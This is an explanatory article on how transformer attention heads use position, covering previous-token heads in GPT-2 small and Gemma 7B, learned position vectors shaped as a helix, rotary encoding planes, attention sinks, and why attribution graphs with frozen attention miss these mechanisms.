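# Position-driven attention in language models: previous-token heads, character counting, order-based retrieval, and what feature attribution shows of them

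## What decides where an attention head looks?

A large language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are mostly words and fragments of words, and the model is nearly always a transformer. A transformer does much of its computation separately at each token, and only its attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head distributes a total attention weight of 1 over the text so far and copies information from the tokens that receive it.

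Where an attention head looks often depends on the content of earlier tokens. Such a head is content-driven, and may favour names, for instance. Other heads are position-driven, meaning they select tokens by where they stand in the text. The simplest example is the previous-token head, which attends one place back whatever token is there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found a few heads in one-layer transformers that strongly prefer certain relative positions. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, a full-sized open model from Google.

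The difference matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and activations. Researchers in that field look for circuits, the parts of a model that together produce some behaviour. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, say that understanding why each head attends where it does is a crucial part of that search. Position makes this harder because it can enter the computation at more than one place.

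### The residual stream and the two halves of a head

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then carries a vector for that token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back to it, so the stream entering any layer is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

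A head applies three matrices of trained weights to the vectors in the stream. The first turns the vector at the current token into a query. The second and third turn the vector at each token the head can attend to into a key and a value. The dot product of a query and a key is the query–key score for that pair of tokens, and a higher score means more attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, also divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The formulas below omit this rescaling.

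Write $x_q$ for the stream at the query token, $x_k$ for the stream at the key token, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the query and key matrices. In the plain case, with no rotary encoding, the score is

$$s = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_k .$$

The head's weights affect where it attends only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Elhage and colleagues call the path through this product the QK circuit. The value matrix and a fourth matrix, which writes the head's output back to the stream, also combine into one product. This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies once the attention weights are set. A head with the QK circuit of a previous-token head could have almost any OV circuit. It might copy the identity of the previous word, or only the fact that the word was a title such as "Aunt".

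### From scores to attention weights

Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax turns them into weights that are all positive and sum to one, by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} .$$

Suppose the head is at "sat" in the three tokens "The cat sat", and its query is (2, 1). The table shows a made-up key for each token, the resulting score and weight, and the same calculation with 5 added to every score.

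| Token | Key | Score | $e^{s}$ | Weight | Score + 5 | $e^{s+5}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.09 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 7 | 1096.6 | 0.67 |
| sat | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.24 |

The head's output at "sat" is 0.09 times the OV circuit's output for "The", plus 0.67 times its output for "cat", plus 0.24 times its output for "sat".

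Adding 5 to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged because it multiplies each exponential by the same factor, $e^5$ or about 148, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Only the differences between keys' scores matter. "Cat" outscores "sat" by 1, so it gets $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as much attention, whatever the two scores are. A part of the score that depends only on the query therefore has no effect on the weights, since it is the same for every key, while a part that differs between keys can change them sharply. If a positional term added 3 to the score for "cat" alone, because "cat" is one place back, its weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.98, and the head would be a fair previous-token head on this input.

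### How position reaches a score

The formula for the attention score does not include token order. If every token could attend to every other, and the model had no other source of position information, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vector at "bites". *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) states the general rule that such a network's output at one position stays the same however the other tokens are reordered. Language models avoid this in four ways.

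- The model adds a learned position vector, one for each absolute position, to the token's embedding at the input. Position then sits in the residual stream beside the word and reaches the score through the ordinary queries and keys.
- Rotary encoding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the stream. Each head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions just before multiplying them, so that the score depends on the offset, which is the query's position minus the key's.
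- The causal mask forbids a token to attend to later ones. The first token therefore has one place to attend to and the hundredth has a hundred, and what a head writes into the stream can depend on that number.
- The model computes a position for itself. Encodings count tokens, so a model that breaks lines at a fixed width has to work out the number of characters since the last newline and keep the result in the stream.

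*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) recounts that GPT-style models first used the learned position vectors. More recent designs often use rotary encoding (RoPE), and *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that do. Both encodings were deliberately chosen to represent position. The mask also affects position, which came as something of a surprise because its purpose is to stop a model from seeing the token it has to predict.

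Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters without positional encodings. On held-out text, these reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for models with learned position vectors (lower perplexity means better prediction). The team then trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict each token's position from its vector. The probes did no better than chance in the first layer, but they detected position within four layers, and by the middle layer they predicted it about as well as in the model with learned position vectors. The team also removed the encoding from a model that has no causal mask and fills in gaps using the text on both sides. Training failed, with a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 with the encoding. Haviv and colleagues conjecture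 that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each token.

For example, suppose a head gives every available token the same score. At the $n$-th token each weight is then $1/n$, and if the OV circuit copies some mark that only the first token has, the head writes that mark into the residual stream at strength $1/n$. This strength halves from the first token to the second but falls by only about one percent from the hundredth to the hundred-and-first, so later positions would be harder to tell apart. Consistent with this, the probes of Haviv and colleagues grow less accurate further into the text.

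The mask is still a poor substitute for a position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on artificial sequences in which the position that mattered was either at the beginning or at the end. Models with rotary encoding or fixed sinusoidal position vectors learned both kinds of bias, while those with the mask alone learned only the bias towards the beginning. So the mask tilts attention towards early tokens and supports a rough count, but this falls far short of being able to pick out any given position.

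It also works less directly than the two encodings. For a given query, every key's weight is divided by the same softmax total, so adding keys scales all the weights down without changing the ratio between any two. The number of keys can affect a head's relative weights only after an earlier head has written that number into the residual stream and the later head has read it.

A single model can get position information by more than one route. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) looked for absolute position in three families of models whose encoding supplies only offsets. For each head, they fitted the best function of the offset, then measured how much more variance the absolute positions could explain. In the most affected heads, absolute positions added 5 percent in Llama, 11 percent in Qwen and 24 percent in Mistral,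 with most of the effect at the first few query positions. To separate the mask's contribution from the stream's, they removed the mask and attributed the remaining effect to the stream. The share that remained ranges from about a tenth to two thirds, depending on the model and the averaging method.

That division is uncertain. They define the measure on scores before softmax, where the head's softmax total has no effect. Removing the mask also changes what every earlier layer writes, as they acknowledge. The evidence that these models' residual streams carry some absolute position information is stronger than the evidence for its exact share.

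### Features, attribution graphs and frozen attention

An activation vector with thousands of entries is hard to interpret. Single neurons are not much easier, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse dictionary is a second model meant to separate these concepts. It is trained to express the first model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a very large set. Each vector in the set is called a feature. A feature is active on few tokens, and people can often say what those tokens have in common, such as being the word "Sally" or a name that follows a title.

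The dictionaries come in several designs. A sparse autoencoder takes activations at one point in the network and reconstructs them. A transcoder reconstructs an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. A crosscoder spans several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The versions trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features. Only about a hundred features are active at any one token. The replacement is far from exact. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the network with transcoders instead of MLPs predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

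Ameisen and colleagues use these features to build attribution graphs, each of which describes one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. An edge gives the influence of one node on another, calculated as the activity of the source multiplied by the total weight of the direct linear paths from source to target. When the two nodes are at different tokens, every such path runs through attention heads.

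These influences add up only if the paths are linear, and softmax is not. The standard fix is to freeze attention. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, first to record every head's attention weights and then with those weights held fixed. A head that attends from "sat" to "cat" with a weight of 0.67 then moves information from "cat" to "sat", scaled by 0.67. The resulting graph captures the OV circuits but leaves out the QK circuits.

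Freezing attention loses little on some prompts, but on others it leaves out what one wanted to know. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the output "Sally", which tells us only that the model copied the earlier word. On the usual account of such copying, a head attends to that token because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. This requires an earlier head, called a previous-token head, to have carried "Aunt" one place forward onto "Sally". Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the previous-token head attends where it does.

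The score can be analyzed the same way, since it is a product of two residual stream vectors, and each can be written as a sum of dictionary features. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this to attribute scores to pairs of features. They mention in a note that rotary encoding adds positional information that the residual stream does not contain.

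The importance of that note is clearest at the first layer. Suppose the word "Aunt" occurs at positions 3 and 9, and a head at position 10 scores both. In a model with learned position vectors, the two stream vectors differ by the difference between their position vectors, and a feature can represent that difference. In a rotary model with no other source of position, both stream vectors are the same embedding of "Aunt". Any dictionary trained on the stream must assign them the same features, yet the head can score them very differently because it rotates the keys only after reading the stream. Deeper in the network, some trace of position may reach the stream through the mask or the model's own computation, and a feature can then represent it, though nothing in the rotary design requires such a feature. It remains unclear how much position-driven heads depend on position stored in the stream,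 where features can represent it, and how much they depend on position applied inside the score.

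## How do learned position vectors steer a head?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses learned position vectors, and interpretability researchers have studied it for years. Its smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 entries. It accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so it has 1,024 position vectors. At the first layer, simple algebra gives the exact effect of these vectors on a head's scores.

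### The first-layer score

Write $e$ for a token's embedding, $p$ for its position vector and $M$ for the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The first layer reads $e + p$ at each token, so the query–key score expands into four terms:

$$(e_q + p_q)^\top M (e_k + p_k) = e_q^\top M e_k + e_q^\top M p_k + p_q^\top M e_k + p_q^\top M p_k .$$

| Term | Depends on | What a large value could do (invented examples) |
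|---|---|---|
| Token–token, $e_q^\top M e_k$ | The two words | "Jackson" attends to "Michael", near or far |
| Token–position, $e_q^\top M p_k$ | The query's word and the key's place | "The" attends to the start of the text |
| Position–token, $p_q^\top M e_k$ | The query's place and the key's word | Tokens late in the text attend to full stops |
| Position–position, $p_q^\top M p_k$ | The two places | Every token attends to its neighbour |

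GPT-2 also adds a trained constant, or bias, to every query and every key. The key bias adds the same amount to every key's score, so softmax cancels it. The query bias $b$ adds two terms, $b^\top W_K e_k$ and $b^\top W_K p_k$, which raise or lower the scores of certain words and positions whatever the query token is. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) derives this six-term form and evaluates its terms from GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text.

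Kamoda and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 reassembles words that its tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens", which becomes "sap" and "iens". In two first-layer heads, "sap" has the highest token–token term of any word in the vocabulary when "iens" is the query. In one of these heads, the top words for "Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". But the numerator of the token–token term is the same whether "sap" is one token back or three hundred, so the preference for the nearby "sap" must come from position. They found that the purely positional terms do favour close keys, and traced this bias to two components of the position vectors, one that changes steadily along the text and one that rises and falls like a sine wave.

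### What layer normalisation does to the four terms

The expansion above leaves out a step. Before a head reads the stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by trained scales and adds a trained shift. Everything except the division is linear or a constant, so one can absorb it into the head's matrices and biases. The division remains. With the other steps absorbed into $M$, the position–position term becomes

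$$\frac{p_q^\top M p_k}{\sigma_q\,\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of the full vectors $e_q + p_q$ and $e_k + p_k$. The other three terms have the same divisor, and the two query-bias terms have only $\sigma_k$. The sum is still exact, but a "positional" term now depends slightly on the words, because the word at the key helps set $\sigma_k$. The token–token term likewise depends slightly on position.

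In practice the mixing is mild. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) showed that the position vectors have fairly stable lengths after the first hundred or so positions and are almost at right angles to the token embeddings, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15. The length of the sum is therefore close to $\sqrt{|e|^2 + C^2}$ for a constant $C$, so it barely depends on position. The divisor in GPT-2 small's first layer stays between about 0.15 and 0.175. A contribution of 6 to the score with a divisor of 0.15 would be about 5.1 with a divisor of 0.175. That difference can matter when two keys have similar scores, but it is rarely enough to create a preference.

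The start of the text is an exception, as position vectors vary more in length there. Kamoda and colleagues attribute the first layer's high scores for the first token to layer normalisation.

### A peak at offset 1

A head becomes a previous-token head if its position–position term is much higher at offset 1 than at any other offset. Suppose the term is higher there by $g$, and all other parts of the score are equal. With $n$ keys available, the previous token gets a weight of

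$$\frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}.$$

To give the previous token 90 percent of the attention, the head needs to score it about 6.1 higher than the other keys when there are 50 keys, and 9.1 higher when there are 1,024. This lead must also exceed any advantage that the token–token term gives an earlier word. The same matrix must match position 2 with position 1, position 500 with position 499, and so on through the whole context. If the 1,024 position vectors were unrelated, encoding all these matches in one matrix would be hard, because each head's queries and keys have only 64 entries.

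Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that the three directions along which GPT-2 small's position vectors vary most account for about 90 percent of their variance. In the space these directions span, successive positions trace a helix. He plotted nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and saw a clear helix in all but the largest, GPT-2 XL. He left position 0 out of the plots because it is always an outlier. Position 1,023 is also an outlier, and the first hundred positions of the OpenAI models seem to lie partly outside these three directions.

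An idealised helix makes the advantage of this shape clear. Let the position vector at position $i$ be

$$p_i = (r\cos\omega i,\; r\sin\omega i,\; c\,i).$$

Rotating the first two coordinates by the angle $-\omega$ turns the circular part of $p_i$ into the circular part of $p_{i-1}$. The rotation is the same for every $i$. If $M$ contains it, the circular part of the position–position term is

$$r^2 \cos\big(\omega(\text{offset} - 1)\big),$$

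which is highest at offset 1 wherever the query stands. A rotation by $N\omega$ would move the peak to offset $N$. The third coordinate needs a constant added to it rather than a rotation. A bias can supply that, and so can $M$ itself if all the position vectors share some fixed component. In this way a model that stores absolute positions can still compute with offsets. Rotary encoding reaches the same end by building the rotation into the head.

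It is less clear why training produces a helix. A straight line would allow the same shift, since each step along it adds the same vector. One commenter on the post suggested that layer normalisation rules out a line. Keeping 1,024 points apart on a line requires very long vectors, and layer normalisation removes most differences in length when it divides by the standard deviation. Coiling the line keeps neighbouring points apart while keeping every point fairly close to the origin. The stable vector lengths Gibson reported are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and Yedidia left the question open.

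### The previous-token heads of GPT-2 small

The usual example of a previous-token head is layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small, written 4.11, with both numbers counted from zero. It became the usual example after *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The circuit for this task includes induction heads, which do the kind of copying that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" and depend on previous-token heads for their keys. To find which earlier heads affect those keys, the study altered each one's contribution to them and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct name. Two heads stood out, 4.11 and 2.2, and both attend mainly to the previous token. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*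 (2026) still lists the same pair.

In 69 of the model's 144 heads, the previous token (offset 1) receives more attention on average than any other offset, though in most of them the preference is weak. Head 3.3, for example, gives the previous token roughly twice the attention of the next-highest offset, while for head 4.11 the ratio is at least about a hundred.

The peaked term described above is poorly suited to these heads because a cosine is nearly flat at its top. If the helix took 200 positions to complete a turn, a key at offset 2 would have 99.95 percent of the peak value at offset 1. A head would need very large weights to turn that difference into a clear preference, and any stray contribution from the words could overturn it.

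The raw scores of head 2.2 suggest a different method, which other early heads such as 3.3 appear to share. Near the query, the score rises steadily with the key's position. The query lines up with the helix's direction of travel rather than with a point on it. For the same 200-position turn, this makes the scores of neighbouring keys differ by about sixty times as much as they would if the query lined up with a point. A rising score would favour the latest token in the text, but the causal mask removes everything after the query, which leaves the query token itself with the highest score. A second component of the head penalises keys that match the query, so the previous token scores highest instead.

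The penalty depends partly on content. When a word appears twice in a row, the previous token also matches the query, and the head gives it less attention too. So head 2.2 picks out a position in the text, but it does so partly by comparing tokens.

Head 4.11's raw scores have a true peak at offset 1, but the peak does not come directly from the model's original position vectors. Averaging those vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens receive the same one, leaves the attention patterns of 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 almost unchanged. These heads must therefore get finer position information from another source, probably the rough token count that early heads can write into the residual stream because of the causal mask.

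This later record of position is easy to examine in a text that repeats one word 1,024 times, because any difference between the streams at two tokens must come from their positions. By layer 2 these differences also trace a helix, which occupies nearly the same three dimensions as the original one but follows a different path through them. Averaging this later record in groups of ten just before head 2.2 badly disrupts that head, but doing the same just before 4.11 does little harm. Preventing the heads in layers 0 to 3 from attending to the previous token does disturb 4.11.

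The simplest interpretation is that head 4.11 combines what several rough previous-token heads have already written into the residual stream. If those heads copied the identity of the previous word to the current token, 4.11 could find that word by matching it. This mechanism is a conjecture, but it would also explain why 4.11 has trouble with immediate repetitions. The tests are informal, mostly attention plots for a few prompts, so they support the general claim that 4.11 combines the output of earlier heads better than they support the details.

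A causal test shows that 4.11 supplies information about which word came before. GPT-2 would normally complete the test prompt with "turtle", because "turtle" followed "ninja" earlier in the prompt. If one redirects 4.11 so that "pirate" appears to have followed "ninja", and doubles the head's output, the model predicts "pirate" with a probability of 65 percent and "turtle" with 26 percent. Without the doubling, little changes, probably because other heads supply the same information.

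### Positional kernels

Most heads are neither pure previous-token heads nor indifferent to position. A positional kernel describes the preference for certain places that a head has before the words come into play. It depends on splitting the key at position $k$ into two parts, $P_k + C_k$. $P_k$ is static, meaning that it is the same for that head and position in every text, while $C_k$ depends on the content. For a query $q$, the kernel is the softmax of the positional part of the scores:

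$$\text{kernel}_k = \frac{e^{q^\top P_k}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top P_j}} .$$

Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the attention weight at $k$ is proportional to the kernel multiplied by a content factor, $e^{q^\top C_k}$. For example, a made-up kernel might give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to offsets 1, 2 and 3. If the content factors are all equal, those are the attention weights. If the content factor at offset 3 is ten times as large as the others, the weights become 0.37, 0.11 and 0.53, and the head attends most to the word three places back.

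At the first layer, $P_k$ can be computed directly from the position vector if we treat the layer-normalisation divisor as constant. The kernel is then the pattern the head would produce on a text of one repeated token. The kernels of GPT-2 small's first-layer heads come in three shapes.

- Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 have a local kernel with a sharp decay, and attend mainly to the last five tokens or so. Heads 0.4 and 0.7 are the two that link "iens" to "sap". The kernel restricts the search to the immediate neighbourhood, where a "sap" probably belongs to the same word.
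- Heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10 have a slowly decaying kernel that extends over about fifty tokens. Most of them depend only weakly on the words, so their output is close to a weighted average of the recent text, which is useful for detecting its topic or language.
- Heads 0.5 and 0.11 have an almost uniform kernel. Head 0.5 attends to earlier copies of the current token, and it can find them at nearly any distance.

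The kernels keep much the same shape when the query word changes, and the local ones move with the query. This is why a single kernel can describe a head. The definition does not guarantee this, because the formula contains $q$, which could in principle give each word its own kernel.

After the first layer, $P_k$ cannot be read directly from the weights. One can estimate it by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts, so that the content averages out and the static part remains. The resulting kernels fall into the same three types. Local kernels are common in the third and fourth layers, while several induction heads have nearly uniform kernels, as expected for heads that must find a match at any position.

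The estimate assumes that the average content is the same at every position. This fails at the first token, which many heads treat specially, so the calculation leaves out the first few positions. Positions that the model computes, such as a token's place in its sentence, are a harder problem. Suppose a head attends only to tokens in the current sentence. The two-hundredth token may open a sentence in one text and end one in another, so averaging over texts removes the information the head uses. The head's kernel might look smooth and unremarkable, and its dependence on sentence position would end up in the content factor. Kernels from deeper layers are therefore only a rough guide.

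### Attention to the first token

Many heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, explain how it arises in GPT-2 small. They used 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, counting from 1, tokens in the second half of a passage give the first position 56 percent of their attention on average. Attention spread evenly over all available tokens would give it about 3 percent.

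The explanation depends on the query bias $b$. At any layer, the score contains the term $b^\top W_K x_k$, which corresponds to the query-bias terms in the first-layer expansion. For a given key, this term is the same for every query, so it can raise that key's score across the whole text. In layers 4 to 11, the term is far larger at the first position than anywhere else.

It becomes so large in two steps. The first layer's MLP transforms the first position vector into one with extreme values on three of its 768 coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, the key matrix and the query bias weight those coordinates heavily. The transformed vector's key points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from all other positions tend to point away from it.

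Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account by changing one part of the model at a time.

| Change | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
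| Swap the original position vectors' directions at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove the key weights for the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Nearly all of the first token's effect comes from its position vector rather than its identity. Two swaps in the output of the first layer's MLP show that later heads rely on the transformed signal, not the original vector.

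This form of attention needs no feature on the query side, because the query's contribution to the attention score is a constant in the head's weights. The positional signal at the key is in the residual stream, where a dictionary feature could represent it. An explanation built only from pairs of active features would miss the interaction, however good its dictionary.

The query bias explains only part of the attention to the first position. With the bias set to zero, that position still receives about seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly, and Ran-Milo and colleagues leave the remaining causes open. The mechanism also does not carry over directly to other models. Many have no query bias and still attend heavily to the first token, as do some transformers without MLPs and others without any position encoding.

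## How does rotary encoding let a head attend to the previous token?

In GPT-2, a previous-token head depends on position information in the residual stream. With rotary encoding, a head does not need that information, because it rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with their positions before taking their dot products. A single first-layer head can therefore attend to the previous token even if every residual stream vector it reads is the same.

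### The score as a sum over planes

Rotary encoding splits the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in its own rotation plane. Each plane has a fixed frequency $g$, in radians per token. The head rotates the point by the angle $mg$ for a query at position $m$, and by $ng$ for a key at position $n$.

Suppose that before turning, the query's point lies at a distance $|q|$ from the origin in direction $\alpha$, and the key's point at a distance $|k|$ in direction $\beta$. The dot product of the two is $|q||k|$ times the cosine of the angle between them. After turning, that angle is

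$$(\alpha + mg) - (\beta + ng) = (\alpha - \beta) + (m - n)g.$$

The positions enter only through $m - n$, which is the offset. The score is the sum of the dot products in all the planes. Writing $\Delta$ for the offset and $\varphi_l$ for $\alpha - \beta$ in plane $l$, we get

$$s = \sum_l |q_l|\,|k_l| \cos(\varphi_l + g_l \Delta).$$

*HiSA* (Borbely, Salzmann and Verscheure, 2026) uses this form to separate content from position. The stream vectors determine the lengths and $\varphi_l$, while position only adds $g_l\Delta$. Moving both tokens a hundred places along the text therefore leaves the score unchanged, provided their stream vectors stay the same. The product $|q_l||k_l|$ is the plane's amplitude, the most it can add to the score.

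A rotary model only has to learn suitable lengths and angles, whereas GPT-2 needs its helix before a head can use such a rotation.

### Fast planes and slow planes

The frequencies follow a fixed schedule. For a query with $d$ entries and a constant $b$, the base, plane $l$ turns by

$$g_l = b^{-2(l-1)/d}$$

radians per token. The original base is 10,000, so the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000. Gemma 7B uses this base, and its heads have queries of 256 entries, which makes 128 planes. Each plane turns about 7 percent more slowly than the one before.

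| Plane in Gemma 7B | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 33 | 0.1 | 63 |
| 65 | 0.01 | 628 |
| 97 | 0.001 | 6,283 |
| 128 | 0.00011 | about 58,500 |

If a query and key are perfectly aligned in plane 1, moving the key by one token cuts that plane's contribution to 54 percent of its amplitude. The same move barely changes plane 128's contribution. Fast planes are therefore unreliable for matching content, because inserting a word between two tokens can reverse the sign of their contribution. Barbero and colleagues concluded that these planes are well suited to picking out an exact offset.

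### A previous-token head with two planes

Their construction makes all keys the same vector and every query a copy of that vector turned back by one step. One step means the angle $g_l$ in each plane, so $\varphi_l = -g_l$ and the score becomes

$$s = \sum_l |q_l|\,|k_l| \cos\big(g_l(\Delta - 1)\big).$$

At offset 1, every cosine equals 1. The query is one position after the previous token, so rotary encoding turns it one step further than that token's key, which cancels the backward turn. The two vectors then point the same way in every plane.

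In this example, two planes have frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and an amplitude of 10 each, and the query is at the eighth token of a text.

| Offset | Fast plane | Slow plane | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 9.95 | 15.35 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 9.95 | 15.35 | 0.008 |
| 3 | −4.16 | 9.80 | 5.64 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | −9.90 | 9.55 | −0.35 | below 0.001 |
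| 5 | −6.54 | 9.21 | 2.67 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 8.78 | 11.61 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 9.60 | 8.25 | 17.86 | 0.103 |

The fast plane separates the previous token from its neighbours, but by offset 7 it has almost completed another turn, so on its own it would give the previous token a weight of 0.59 and the key at offset 7 a weight of 0.40. The slow plane hardly distinguishes neighbours and on its own would give the previous token a weight of only 0.19, but it lowers the score at offset 7 enough that the two keys no longer score nearly the same.

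Adding a third plane with the same amplitude and a frequency of 0.32 raises the previous token's weight to 0.99. At offset 7, where the other two planes are nearly in phase, the third is well out of phase. Longer vectors also raise the weight, by increasing the amplitudes. Doubling both amplitudes in the two-plane head doubles every gap between scores, and softmax exponentiates these gaps, so the weight also rises to 0.99.

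Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any maximum text length and any target weight below 1, a rotary head with long enough vectors can give the previous token more than that weight. The proof relies on the fact that no whole number of tokens brings a plane back exactly to its starting position. For example, a plane that turns by 1 radian per token needs $2\pi$ tokens for a full turn, and $\pi$ is irrational. The previous token therefore always has the highest score, and longer vectors can widen its lead as far as necessary.

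The previous token's lead over another key can be very small. The fast plane has made almost exactly ten more turns at offset 64 than at offset 1, and the slow plane almost exactly one more. The key at offset 64 scores 19.86, so it gets 87 percent as much attention as the previous token. A two-plane head would need much longer vectors to work on a text of that length.

As with GPT-2's helix, a different turn moves the peak to another offset. With no turn, the peak is at offset 0 and the head attends to the current token. Barbero and colleagues call this a diagonal head because its attention weights form a diagonal line when plotted.

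Real tokens have different embeddings, so a trained head can only make their keys approximately identical. It could do so if all the stream vectors share a component, by using the key matrix to amplify that component and shrink the rest. The shared component need not contain information about position, so a feature that represents it cannot explain why the head prefers offset 1.

### Why a head without position encoding cannot do the same

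Suppose a text consists of a start token followed by the same word twice. Without a position encoding, the first layer receives the same vector at both copies, so their keys are the same and a head at the second copy must score them equally. Each copy gets less than half the attention, because the start token takes some. The head therefore cannot give nearly all its attention to the previous token, or to the current one, whatever its weights. With rotary encoding, the two copies have offsets of 1 and 0, so their scores can differ.

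Barbero and colleagues use this counterexample to prove that no single head without position encoding can reliably produce either pattern. The limit applies to a head that reads identical vectors. Probes by Haviv and colleagues suggest that the causal mask can add position information to the residual stream over several layers, and a later head could then use it. Barbero and colleagues accept that a sequence of heads might produce these patterns. But Gemma 7B has a previous-token head in its first layer, where no earlier head can have supplied the information.

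### Position-driven heads in Gemma 7B

To find out which planes Gemma uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane over ten Shakespeare quotations. A plane's contribution to the score cannot exceed its amplitude, so a plane with short vectors has little influence.

At every layer, most of the length is in the slowest planes. The fast planes are noticeably active mainly in the first and last layers. Rotary encoding does not turn the value vectors, and they lack this pattern, so the concentration in slow planes probably comes from the rotation. The distribution for queries is much the same across Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Length is also concentrated in the slow planes in Llama 3.1 8B, although its rotary base is 500,000.

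Head 5, a diagonal head, and head 8, a previous-token head, depend much more on the fastest planes than the other fourteen heads in Gemma's first layer. One diagonal head in Gemma's last layer and one in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B also rely mainly on these planes. Barbero and colleagues found that heavy use of these planes consistently indicates a position-driven head. They do not know what diagonal heads are for, because copying a token's information to itself duplicates what the residual stream already does. They suggest that diagonal heads could be a fault of training.

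The construction needs the right angles as well as long vectors in the fast planes, so length alone doesn't show that Gemma uses it. If the angles are right, the score at the preferred offset should be close to the product of the full lengths of the query and key, the highest score the two could have. The comparison below covers a few tokens of one text.

| Head in Gemma 7B | Score at its preferred offset, as a share of the maximum |
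|---|---|
| Diagonal head, first layer | 70 to 81 percent |
| Diagonal head, last layer | 80 to 91 percent |
| Previous-token head, first layer | 18 to 45 percent |

The diagonal heads fit the construction well, but the previous-token head fits it more loosely. Barbero and colleagues expected this because the head has to learn a different backward turn for each plane. The head still works, since the previous token scores between 10 and 31 points higher than the current one. A lead of 9.1 over every other key would give the previous token 90 percent of the attention among 1,024 keys. However, the measurements compare only the previous and current tokens, so they do not show how far the previous token leads the other keys.

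### A head that checks both position and content

Gemma also has a head that attends to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe. In "I'm", the token "m" attends to the apostrophe. If the previous token is anything else, the head attends to the start token, a special marker at the beginning of every text.

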